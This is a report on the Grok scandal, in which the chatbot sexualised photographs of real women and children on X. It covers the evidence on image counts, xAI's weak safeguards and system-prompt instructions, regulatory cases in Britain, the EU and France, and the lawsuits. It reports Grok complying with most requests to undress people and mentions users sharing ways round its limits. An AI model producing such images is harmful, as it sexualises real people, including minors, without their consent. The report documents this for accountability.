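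The overall figures are more consistent. The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual images, then checked some of the results by hand. Its count of 1.8 million sexual images of women over nine days is compatible with CCDH's 3 million over 11 days, because CCDH also counted images of men and children.

### Why 23,000 is not a count of CSAM

The Daily Aus reported CCDH's finding as one piece of child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds. That rate matches CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images in 11 days, but CCDH was counting sexualised images, and under its definition underwear or swimwear could be enough for an image to count. Nobody assessed the 101 pictures against any country's criminal law. The estimate also covers images of every origin, not only altered photographs of real children.

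By 8 January, IWF analysts, who apply a legal test, had found nothing from Grok on X that they considered clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). The IWF had not examined 4.6 million images, so it could have missed illegal ones. AI Forensics documented edits that put minors in erotic positions, which can be enough to make an image indecent under English law. Some of the images on X were therefore probably CSAM in Britain, but there is no sound basis for estimating how many.

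The IWF found criminal images outside X. Users of a dark-web forum boasted that they had used Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, to make sexualised and topless pictures of girls aged 11 to 13, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). Ngaire Alexander, head of the IWF's hotline, said the images appeared to come from the tool. Someone then used them to make more extreme content, according to MLex's *X’s Grok linked to child sexual imagery, Internet Watch Foundation says* (2026).

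The IWF could judge the images for itself, but it relied at least partly on what the forum's users said to attribute them to Grok. The users had little obvious reason to lie about which tool they used, though they might have been boasting or mistaken. The IWF later observed that some offenders avoid Grok for fear that the company will identify them, but others evidently took the risk.

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Most of the documented images of minors on X showed them in bikinis or other revealing clothing, which is consistent with his statement, but xAI's own policy banned such images with or without nudity. If Grok made the topless images on the forum, it did generate the kind of image Musk said he was unaware of.

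X was also slow to remove sexualised images of children. About 29% of those in CCDH's sample (29 of 101) were still on the platform on 15 January, the day after the block.

### Bad actors or weak safeguards?

xAI blames the people who made the requests. In November 2026, after Virginia and Oregon sued, it said that they had deliberately broken its terms and had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. xAI said it had acted promptly to tighten the protections on Grok Imagine once it found the misuse. It also keeps adjusting them "as abusers change tactics", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), and reports offenders to law enforcement. Musk had offered a similar explanation in January, when he said that "adversarial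 hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected.

This explanation has some support, since Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded instructions for getting past Grok's limits. People who wanted the most explicit material may well have needed those instructions. But the explanation does not account for the public edits on X. AI Forensics found that users made those with simple requests and had no safeguard to get around. The Reuters reporters also made their requests in ordinary language, and often told Grok outright that the person had not consented.

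Whether xAI acted promptly depends on when it should have noticed the problem. It limited editing to subscribers 12 days after the image of the two girls and announced the block after 17 days. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok produced about 2,100 sexualised images that appeared to show children on each day of that period. People had complained about Grok undressing women since at least the previous June. The share of revealing images on X fell sharply within two weeks of xAI acting, which suggests that it could have prevented much of the abuse by acting earlier.

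Critics blame the problem on how xAI built and ran Grok. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature". His evidence includes Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model's answers. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the prompt instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

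The first instruction could plausibly make a model more willing to alter a stranger's photograph. The instruction about "teenage" and "girl" seems more relevant to pictures made from a written description, since in an edit the child's age has to be judged from the photograph. Spicy mode is also only an indirect explanation, because xAI offered it to verified adult subscribers, whereas ordinary accounts could make the edits on X in December. But it shows that xAI had chosen to let its image tools produce sexual content, which made reliable checks on age and consent more important.

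Former employees describe how that choice affected their work. xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing output, so that the model would not learn to make it. By summer 2025, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, that had changed, and a person working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. The same person often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. The estimate is one anonymous worker's impression, but it is close to the 82% Reuters measured in its first round.

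Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children, two people told the Post. The safety teams also had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI. X typically relied on hash matching to find abuse imagery, and this method did not automatically catch newly edited pictures.

xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team worked on preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, so the number does not include everyone at X and xAI who worked on abuse. A small group of senior leaders shared the wider responsibility for safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December, just before the surge, that they were leaving. CNN's source says that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder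 exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*, a former employee likewise says that Musk saw safety measures as censorship.

Most of these accounts are anonymous, and some may come from people who left on bad terms. But the Post also obtained internal documents, and the published instructions and plain-language tests do not depend on anyone's memory. Together, this evidence suggests that weak safeguards explain what happened on X better than determined misuse does. A company that set out to allow sexual images of adults and gave too little thought to who would be in the photographs could have produced the same result, so the evidence does not prove that xAI wanted sexualised pictures of children.

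The commercial motive is harder to establish. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and Musk celebrated its rise in the app charts. The scandal probably brought in some of the new users, but the increase came after xAI had opened the feature, so we can't infer xAI's motive from it. xAI has since advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect child-safety violations.

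## What have regulators outside the United States done about Grok?

Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal cases against X in January 2026, and as of early December neither had decided whether the company broke the law. Ofcom has obtained changes to Grok, but neither regulator has imposed a penalty over the images. A French criminal investigation could implicate Musk personally, and data-protection authorities in Ireland and Britain have asked whether Grok used people's photographs lawfully. Indonesia and Malaysia took the most drastic step by briefly blocking the chatbot altogether in January.

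### Ofcom opens a case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, three days after Grok's account posted about "lapses in safeguards", and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X answered on time, and xAI replied the same day. After a quick review of the evidence, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Two days later, X announced its block on revealing edits of real people. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued the investigation because it still wanted to know what had gone wrong.

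Ofcom is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish firm that provides X in Europe. Its job is to judge whether X's precautions were good enough, not to tell platforms which posts to delete. The Online Safety Act required X to assess the risk that people in the UK would come across illegal content and to take measures against it. X also had to assess risks to children and use age checks to keep them away from pornography. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children in July, so all of them applied when X opened image editing to every account that December.

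A platform must also update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. This may be the easiest duty for Ofcom to test, because it can check X's records without working out how many images were illegal or whether a better filter would have stopped them. If X never assessed the risks of letting anyone use Grok to alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result, it will have trouble arguing that the change was too small to need an assessment. X could more easily dispute a breach of the duty to prevent illegal content, because the Act requires only proportionate measures.

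### From evidence to a fine

In an investigation under the Act, Ofcom first gathers evidence through legally binding information requests. It sent X the first of these the week after it opened the case. X must answer accurately, completely and on time, or face a fine for that failure alone.

Ofcom issues a provisional notice of contravention if the evidence gives it reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties. The notice sets out Ofcom's view and the evidence behind it, and X can then reply in full. Ofcom considers the reply before making a final decision, and it may drop some or all of its provisional findings.

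If its final decision goes against X, the regulator could order the company to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with £2 billion of such revenue, the maximum fine would be £200 million.

In the most serious cases of continuing failure, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it in the UK. The court may grant the order only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek such blocks routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

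### Why the Act covers X better than Grok

Ofcom opened its case against X but not xAI, although both had answered its questions. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app and website. The Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users encounter one another's content. A chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

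Grok may not meet all three conditions. But even when a chatbot falls partly within the Act, the illegal-content duties cover only material that users share with one another or encounter through search. They usually do not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web.

In the earlier example, a girl's selfie is edited to show her in a bikini. If a user asks for the edit in a reply on X, Grok posts the result where other people can see it, and X's duties apply. If the same user uploads the selfie to the Grok app and keeps the result, the illegal-content duties don't apply to xAI, even if the picture is indecent under English law. If the user later posts the picture on X, X's duties apply to it. For a pornographic image, the Act would require xAI to use age checks to keep children from seeing it, but that rule would not stop the app from making the image for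 an adult.

The gap protects the company but not the user, who may still commit a crime by making or possessing the picture. It matters because X's block of 14 January covered Grok's account on X, while reporters could still make sexualised images of real people with Grok's app and website. Ofcom's powers were therefore clearest over the Grok account on X, the part of the service that had improved most.

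In February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI under the rules on pornography and age checks. It left any change to its powers to the government and Parliament.

### What Ofcom had obtained by October

Ofcom gave its next substantial update on 14 October. It had used its formal powers to collect what it called an extensive amount of information, and it narrowed the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that, only under specific conditions, accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could still access some pornography behind X's age checks. The fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it.

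Ofcom then set aside the duties on the children's risk assessment, protecting children from harmful content, and handling complaints about that content. It made no finding on them and may return to them if new information comes up.

Ofcom's case still covers sexualised images of children, because CSAM is illegal content whoever sees it and Ofcom has kept the duties on illegal content. It set aside the duties on what children can see on X, including adult pornography. This is nearly the reverse of its case against the nudify company Itai Tech, which it fined for missing age checks without ruling on the images the site produced.

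According to Ofcom's October update, investigators have been looking at how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X's moderators responded to reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found sexualised images of children still on X after the block, which is relevant to the investigation of X's moderation. The images alone would not prove a breach, because Ofcom would need to know which of them were illegal and when X learned of them.

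The update also describes changes to the standalone Grok service. Around the time Ofcom opened its case, and after contact with Ofcom, xAI restricted people from using it to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. xAI later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic images with Grok, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

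These are real concessions, since the Act gave Ofcom little power over image-making in the app. It is less clear how well the first restriction worked, because Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images with most of their requests in late January. Some of the reporters may have been outside Britain, or the restriction may not have covered all the pictures they requested, but Ofcom published no test results that would settle this. The later limit on pornography depends on the user's internet address, so users could probably get around it with a virtual private network.

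At the start of December the case was still open and Ofcom had not announced a provisional view. In October it had said that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

### The European Commission takes over

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, began by ordering X on 8 January to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. This extended an order from January 2025 that concerned X's algorithms. Such an order prevents a company from deleting records that investigators may want later, but does not imply that the company has broken the law.

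The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok's functions in the EU, including the risk that people would spread sexual deepfakes and CSAM. It is also examining whether X submitted a special risk assessment to the Commission before introducing functions that would critically affect the platform's risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a reason to investigate rather than a finding against X.

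The Commission took over from regulators in the member states when it opened the case, so they can no longer enforce the Act against X for the same suspected breaches, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026), a summary by the London law firm RPC. This avoids 27 overlapping investigations, but the outcome now depends on how quickly the Commission works.

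The procedure resembles Ofcom's. The Commission issues preliminary findings if it thinks a company has broken the Act, the company replies, and the Commission then decides. It may fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also order urgent interim measures, or end a case by accepting commitments from the company that become binding.

As of 6 November, the European Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no preliminary findings about Grok. The list also gives dates for earlier cases, which help show whether the Grok case is unusually slow.

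| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 |
| X, transparency | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 |
| X, Grok | 26 January 2026 | None by 6 November 2026 | Pending |

The Commission took about seven months to reach preliminary findings in X's transparency case and nine in Temu's. By the date of the list, it had already spent more than nine months on Grok, slightly longer than in either case. Those two cases each took well over a year and a half to end in a fine.

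The TikTok Lite case went much faster. TikTok had launched an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and, the same day, told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. The Commission had less reason to seek interim measures over Grok, because X had announced its block 12 days before the proceedings began. But AI Forensics had found sexual images of apparent minors after the block, and interim measures might have put more pressure on X and xAI to address what the block had missed.

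### X's three risk reports

The Digital Services Act is meant to make platforms identify such problems before their users do. X must publish a report on its systemic risks every year, and it has produced three. Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined them for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. She published her main findings on 3 December, while the Commission's case was still pending, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

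Vergnolle looked at the legal and technical links between X and Grok and identified three variants of Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case, even if X argues that Grok is a separate product made by a separate company. This seems right for the edits that appeared as public replies on X, because a user could request a picture, receive it and show it to others without leaving the platform. The argument is harder to apply to an image that someone makes on Grok's own website and never posts.

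The timing of the reports gives X another possible defence. X may have finished all its annual reports before it opened image editing to every account in December 2025, in which case they could not have covered that launch. But Grok was already on the platform, and people had publicly complained since at least June 2025 that users were asking it to undress women. The Act also requires a special assessment before a company introduces a function with a critical effect on its risks, and finishing the annual reports too early would not excuse X from that requirement.

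Vergnolle also criticises how the reports treat children. They mostly discuss age checks and minors' access to X, and give less attention to other ways children could be harmed. One report describes CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but concludes that X has the risk under control and calls the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". X may have meant the risk that remained after its safeguards, which would make the label more reasonable. But those safeguards relied heavily on hash matching, so a low rating based on them would have been wrong for Grok's newly edited photographs.

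The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 23,000 Grok images covers sexualised images, a wider category than CSAM, but Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. This error weakens her claim that there is little doubt about the illegality in this case. It does not affect her finding about the reports, because the Commission would not need to classify any images to decide that X failed to assess Grok.

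### The Commission's other cases against X

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 because its blue checkmarks misled users about whose identity X had verified, and because X gave too little information about advertisements and too little data to researchers. The fine did not concern Grok's images. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to put this right and gave X six months to carry it out, according to Anews' *EU accepts Musk’s proposed changes to X* (2026).

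X is nevertheless challenging the fine at the EU's General Court. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge, and a Commission spokesman replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press). The Commission can expect similar opposition if it fines X over Grok.

A third case, open since December 2023, concerns the systems that choose which posts X shows each user. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to cover X's switch to recommendations based on Grok. The extension does not address whether Grok edits photographs of children.

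### Ireland and Britain examine the use of photographs

A recognisable photograph of a child is personal data, and a company needs a lawful basis to process it. Data-protection authorities can therefore investigate Grok even if a picture is not pornographic and nobody shares it.

In early January, Italy's data protection authority was among the first to warn that using AI to undress people in pictures could seriously breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and might also be a crime, especially where the pictures showed minors.

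Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU authority for X because the company's European base is in Ireland. It opened an inquiry on 17 February under four articles of the GDPR. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, these cover the general principles for processing data, the need for a lawful basis, data protection by design, and the duty to assess the impact of risky processing beforehand. The last of these concerns whether X considered the dangers before it launched the feature, which Ofcom and the European Commission are also investigating.

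In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, the same day Ofcom explained the limits of its own powers. The investigation covers both the development and use of Grok. The ICO is asking whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images.

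The ICO can therefore investigate some cases that Ofcom cannot. If a user uploads a girl's selfie to the Grok app and keeps the altered picture, no other user encounters it, but the app has still processed her photograph. However, data-protection law may not cover a picture of an invented child who resembles nobody, because it may not be anyone's personal data. The photographs used to train the model may still be personal data.

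In May 2026, Privacy International still described both inquiries as tests of the law. It argues that they changed how regulators saw the problem, from harmful content that a platform should moderate to possible misuse of personal data by the company itself. If the authorities accept this view, xAI could not simply blame the person who typed the request, because the company has its own duties when it processes the photograph.

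### The criminal investigation in France

When the Grok images appeared, Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. On 2 January two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, alerted them to the sexual deepfakes, and the prosecutors added these to the case. The offence the prosecutors named carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

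French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, with help from Europol. By then the investigation also covered Holocaust denial by Grok, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

On 7 May, the Paris prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation and put investigating judges in charge. It asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). This status applies to named suspects and comes before any decision on a trial. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect as being placed under formal investigation. The suspected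 offences now include complicity in distributing child pornography (Reuters' term) and the creation of sexual deepfakes with Grok.

Musk said in July 2025, before the Grok images, that the French investigation was politically motivated. Pavel Durov, who runs Telegram and is under formal investigation in Paris, has also accused France of using criminal cases to suppress free speech. Neither objection addresses the suspicion about images of children, which French authorities added later and based on pictures visible on X.

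Criminal investigators may be able to establish what Musk and his managers intended, which regulators have less reason to pursue. Prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. The rise in Grok's downloads that January cannot prove this, but internal messages might. Complicity is harder to prove than a poor risk assessment, because prosecutors must connect particular people or companies to other people's crimes.

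The case could take years. According to Blick's *Le patron de Telegram interrogé durant six heures à Paris*, Durov became a formal suspect in 2024, and judges questioned him for the fourth time in July 2026, with no trial in sight. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, used a book about her work to call again for Musk to become a formal suspect.

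### Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Both governments objected to sexual deepfakes made without the subjects' consent. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced further safeguards. On 1 February, Indonesia restored access conditionally after X promised specific measures.

Unlike Ofcom, the two governments could cut off access without first showing that X's systems were inadequate or giving the company months to answer. X announced its worldwide block on revealing image edits four days after Indonesia acted, so the threat of losing more countries may have had some effect. We can't separate that effect from other pressures on X, since Ofcom had opened its case that week and criticism was growing in many other places.

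When SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, prepared to sell shares in April 2026, it warned investors that inquiries into sexualised images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past" (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). SpaceX cited the Irish inquiry in the filing as an example of this risk.

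Blocking Grok also cuts off people who use it for ordinary purposes, and it doesn't change what users in other countries can do. A block gives a government bargaining power but produces no record of why the safeguards failed. India, Japan and the Philippines were among the other governments that opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok, according to a Reuters count that Privacy International cites.

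### Quick changes and slow decisions

Ofcom has argued for patience from the start. In February it said that investigations of this kind typically take months, and that a fair process is essential if decisions are to be "robust, effective" and able to "stick". The Commission similarly tells critics who call it hesitant that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it aims to improve services, not to hand out fines on principle. By December it had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases under the Digital Services Act but had fined only three companies, according to *Soziale Medien*, a report from the German regional newspaper inSüdthüringen.

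X's lawsuit over the €120 million fine supports this argument. With its resources, and now the US government's support, X will look for any procedural mistake. If a court annulled a decision on Grok because Ofcom or the Commission had rushed it, other AI companies could conclude that the law had little force.

Ofcom also got results without issuing a decision. X changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, and the share of revealing images on X fell sharply. xAI later accepted limits on the standalone service that the Act may not have allowed Ofcom to impose. The early changes helped children whose photographs people were altering at the time far more than a fine a year later would have.

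But Ofcom was not the only source of pressure, so the January changes can't be credited mainly to its approach. Companies can also reverse voluntary changes. Ofcom's separate agreement with X on terrorism and hate content illustrates another weakness, which is that a company can keep its promise without fixing the problem that led to it. X promised in May to review user reports within an average of 24 hours, and at least 85% of them within 48. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom still has concerns about whether X takes down the illegal material.

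The delay in ruling on the case also leaves other companies unsure how much they must do before they add an image editor to a social network. In October, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of a new Instagram feature before launch. A decision on X's risk assessments would have helped clarify what the law requires.

Due process is a good reason for Ofcom not to have sought a block or imposed an immediate fine. It explains less well why Ofcom had issued no provisional view after almost 11 months, since a provisional view lets X see the case and answer it. Ofcom fined Itai Tech about six months after it began investigating, although a site with no apparent age checks is a much simpler case than a large platform's handling of a new AI tool. The volume of evidence may justify a longer investigation of X as a whole, but Ofcom could perhaps have first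 decided whether X assessed the risks of the December launch, which looks like a narrower question.

The table gives the latest position found for each case.

| Authority | Legal basis | Opened | Interim change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | X fixed its age checks; xAI limited standalone Grok, partly for UK users only | No provisional view announced by early December |
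| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | 26 January 2026 | None listed; X's main block came earlier | No preliminary findings by 6 November; pending on 3 December |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | UK data-protection law | 3 February 2026 | None reported by May | Unresolved in May |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | 17 February 2026 | None reported by May | Unresolved in May |
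| Paris prosecutors and judges | French criminal law | Grok images added on 2 January 2026; judges in charge from 7 May | None reported | Prosecutors still wanted Musk made a formal suspect in late August |
| Indonesia | Government power to block online services | 10 January 2026 | X promised specific measures | Access restored conditionally on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Regulator's power to restrict online services | 11 January 2026 | X introduced further safeguards | Access restored on 23 January |

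## Who answers in court for what a generator makes, the company or the user?

No court appears to have decided yet whether xAI must compensate people whose photographs Grok sexualised. A judge in Amsterdam has gone furthest, ordering xAI in March 2026 to stop Grok from making such images, but did not decide whether the company is liable. In the United States, xAI faces more than a dozen lawsuits from people who say Grok made sexual images of them as adults or as minors, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. Virginia, Oregon, New Mexico and the city of Baltimore have also sued. Most of the American rulings so far concern preliminary questions, such as whether a case belongs in California or Texas.

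### A defective product or a misused tool

Most of the plaintiffs treat Grok as a product. US law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective design, and in many states the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible. On this theory, xAI left out safeguards that its competitors use and is responsible for harm it could have foreseen. A negligence claim is similar but focuses on how carefully the company behaved.

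xAI treats Grok as a tool. The user chooses the photograph and types the request, in breach of xAI's terms and often of the criminal law. Courts are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer when someone deliberately commits a crime with its product, and a camera maker does not normally answer for abuse that someone photographs. The comparison is weaker for a hosted generator, because a camera maker can't inspect each picture or refuse to take it.

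The user and the company can both be liable for the same image. A man who sexualises a girl's photograph can go to prison, as several makers of AI-generated CSAM have, and the company can still owe her compensation if its carelessness made the abuse easier. Courts have to decide whether the user's crime relieves the company of responsibility. In the United States, they may first have to decide whether the law allows them to consider the company's responsibility.

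### Why Section 230 may not protect xAI

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a boy uses another company's app to make a fake nude of a girl and posts it on X, she would have difficulty suing X for publishing it. The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions, and since 2018 it has allowed some civil claims over sex trafficking.

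Section 230 protects a company only when the content comes from someone else, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content counts as a provider of it. When a user has Grok undress a girl, the user supplies her photograph and a short instruction, and xAI's model generates the picture of her body. xAI's best argument is probably that the user decided what the image would show and Grok only carried out the instruction. The girl's lawyers could reply that the model created the part that makes the image unlawful.

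In 2008, the federal appeals court that covers California considered a related question in a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The site lost its protection for a questionnaire that made users state preferences about housemates' sex and family status, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. It kept its protection for a blank box where users could write what they liked. Grok's request field resembles that box, but Grok makes something new from what users write, while Roommates.com only published it.

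A company does not lose Section 230 protection just because it uses AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* that Section 230 protected X from claims over a suspended account, even though X had allegedly used AI to select the account for suspension. However, the case did not involve AI-generated images.

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In a case about whether Meta, TikTok and Snap made their apps addictive to children, a federal judge ruled that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred only some of the main claims, Courthouse News reported. Those apps mostly carry users' material, so the argument for letting a design claim proceed should be at least as strong when the company's own model makes the image. But by early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether Section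 230 covers images that Grok generates.

### The main civil cases

| Case | Main allegation | Remedy sought | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, New York, January 2026 | Grok sexualised photographs of her, including some from childhood | Damages and an order against further images | xAI moved it to federal court and countersued in Texas |
| Four pseudonymous plaintiffs, San José, January | Product liability, negligence and other wrongs | Relief for a proposed class of people depicted | Judge refused to pause or move it on 28 September |
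| Five Jane Does, San José, March | Defective design, producing CSAM and other wrongs | Better safeguards and money | Amended in July to add plaintiffs and Stability AI |
| Baltimore, March | Deceptive marketing of Grok's image tools | Penalties, restitution and design changes | Filed |
| Offlimits, Amsterdam, February | Unlawful undressing and facilitating CSAM | Bans backed by daily penalties | Interim order granted on 26 March |
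| Jess Asato, London | Grok users generated sexualised images of her | A ruling that xAI is liable | xAI denies the claims |
| A survivor of abuse, California, August | xAI trained Grok on abusive images that it had generated | Relief for a proposed class | Filed |
| Virginia and Oregon, 23 November | Misleading consumers about safeguards | Penalties, surrender of profits and court orders | Filed |

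A proposed class action covers people beyond the named plaintiffs only if a judge certifies the class. None of the three American ones in the table appears to have reached that stage.

### People depicted as minors

The January case in San José began with a South Carolina woman who had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. Grok altered it to show her in a bikini. She says the image stayed up for three days, more than 100 people saw it, and X refused to remove it. She made 11 claims (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). She also alleges that xAI did not properly "red team" Grok, or have testers try to make it misbehave, and that standard safeguards would have prevented the image.

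One of the four plaintiffs now in the case alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. She learned of his arrest on CSAM charges in February, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The images did not appear on X, and the court filings do not describe her as an X user. Her claim therefore concerns xAI's responsibility for the generator, not what a social network should remove. X's terms of service also seem unlikely to bind her.

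xAI asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas. The judge declined to do either, according to Konnath (2026), in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July the court had also let the plaintiffs stay anonymous, finding it reasonable for them to fear retaliation, as reported by Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The second ruling matters for anyone depicted as a child, since suing under her real name would draw more attention to the images.

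Three teenagers from Tennessee, two of them listed as minors in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), brought the March case. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), say that people used Grok to turn real photographs of them into CSAM, and that xAI knowingly profited from this, including by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. In July two more women joined, and the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant. The five accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking ventures and creating a public nuisance, according to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. The trafficking claim may be partly a precaution, because it could survive even if a court decided that Section 230 protects Grok's output.

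One of the new plaintiffs, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph taken when she was about 11. She says xAI sent NCMEC only one report about her, without the images, and did not provide his internet address despite several requests from officials. If this is true, the tool theory offers little defence against that part of her claim, because reporting was xAI's own responsibility. But NCMEC has said that the law does not require companies to include enough information for investigators to act on, so a poor report may not have been illegal.

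The three Tennessee plaintiffs now allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image tools. Their allegations against both companies could be true, because an app can use more than one company's model, but they will need to show which model made the pictures.

The plaintiffs also argue that Stability AI knew how to build a safer product. The company filtered sexual content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, users complained, and a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content, according to research cited by NPR. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Annika Martin, says the company removed the protection to win users back. This history is fairly good evidence that a safer design was feasible, but it doesn't show that such a design would have prevented these images, since people could have used an earlier version or retrained the filtered one. Stability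 AI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

The August case would make the user's role almost irrelevant. The plaintiff alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok make non-consensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then uses them to train the chatbot, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This differs from Thiel's finding about LAION-5B, which concerned abuse images that developers had collected from the web. xAI decides what to train Grok on, so it could not blame a user for that decision. The allegation will be difficult to prove without xAI's training records.

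### The states sue over what xAI told consumers

Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue over Grok, using consumer-protection laws that give them a simpler case than a victim has. Virginia does not need to prove which user made a particular image if it can show that xAI and X misled people about their safeguards. Section 230 should also matter less to that part of the case, since the companies made the statements themselves.

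Virginia's main example is X's announcement in January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Rankin reports that the state calls the companies' statements about the changes "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make such images with the separate app and website. xAI could plausibly answer that the announcement described the block as applying to Grok's account on X, and promised restrictions in the app only where the images were illegal. A court may have to decide whether an ordinary reader would have noticed the difference.

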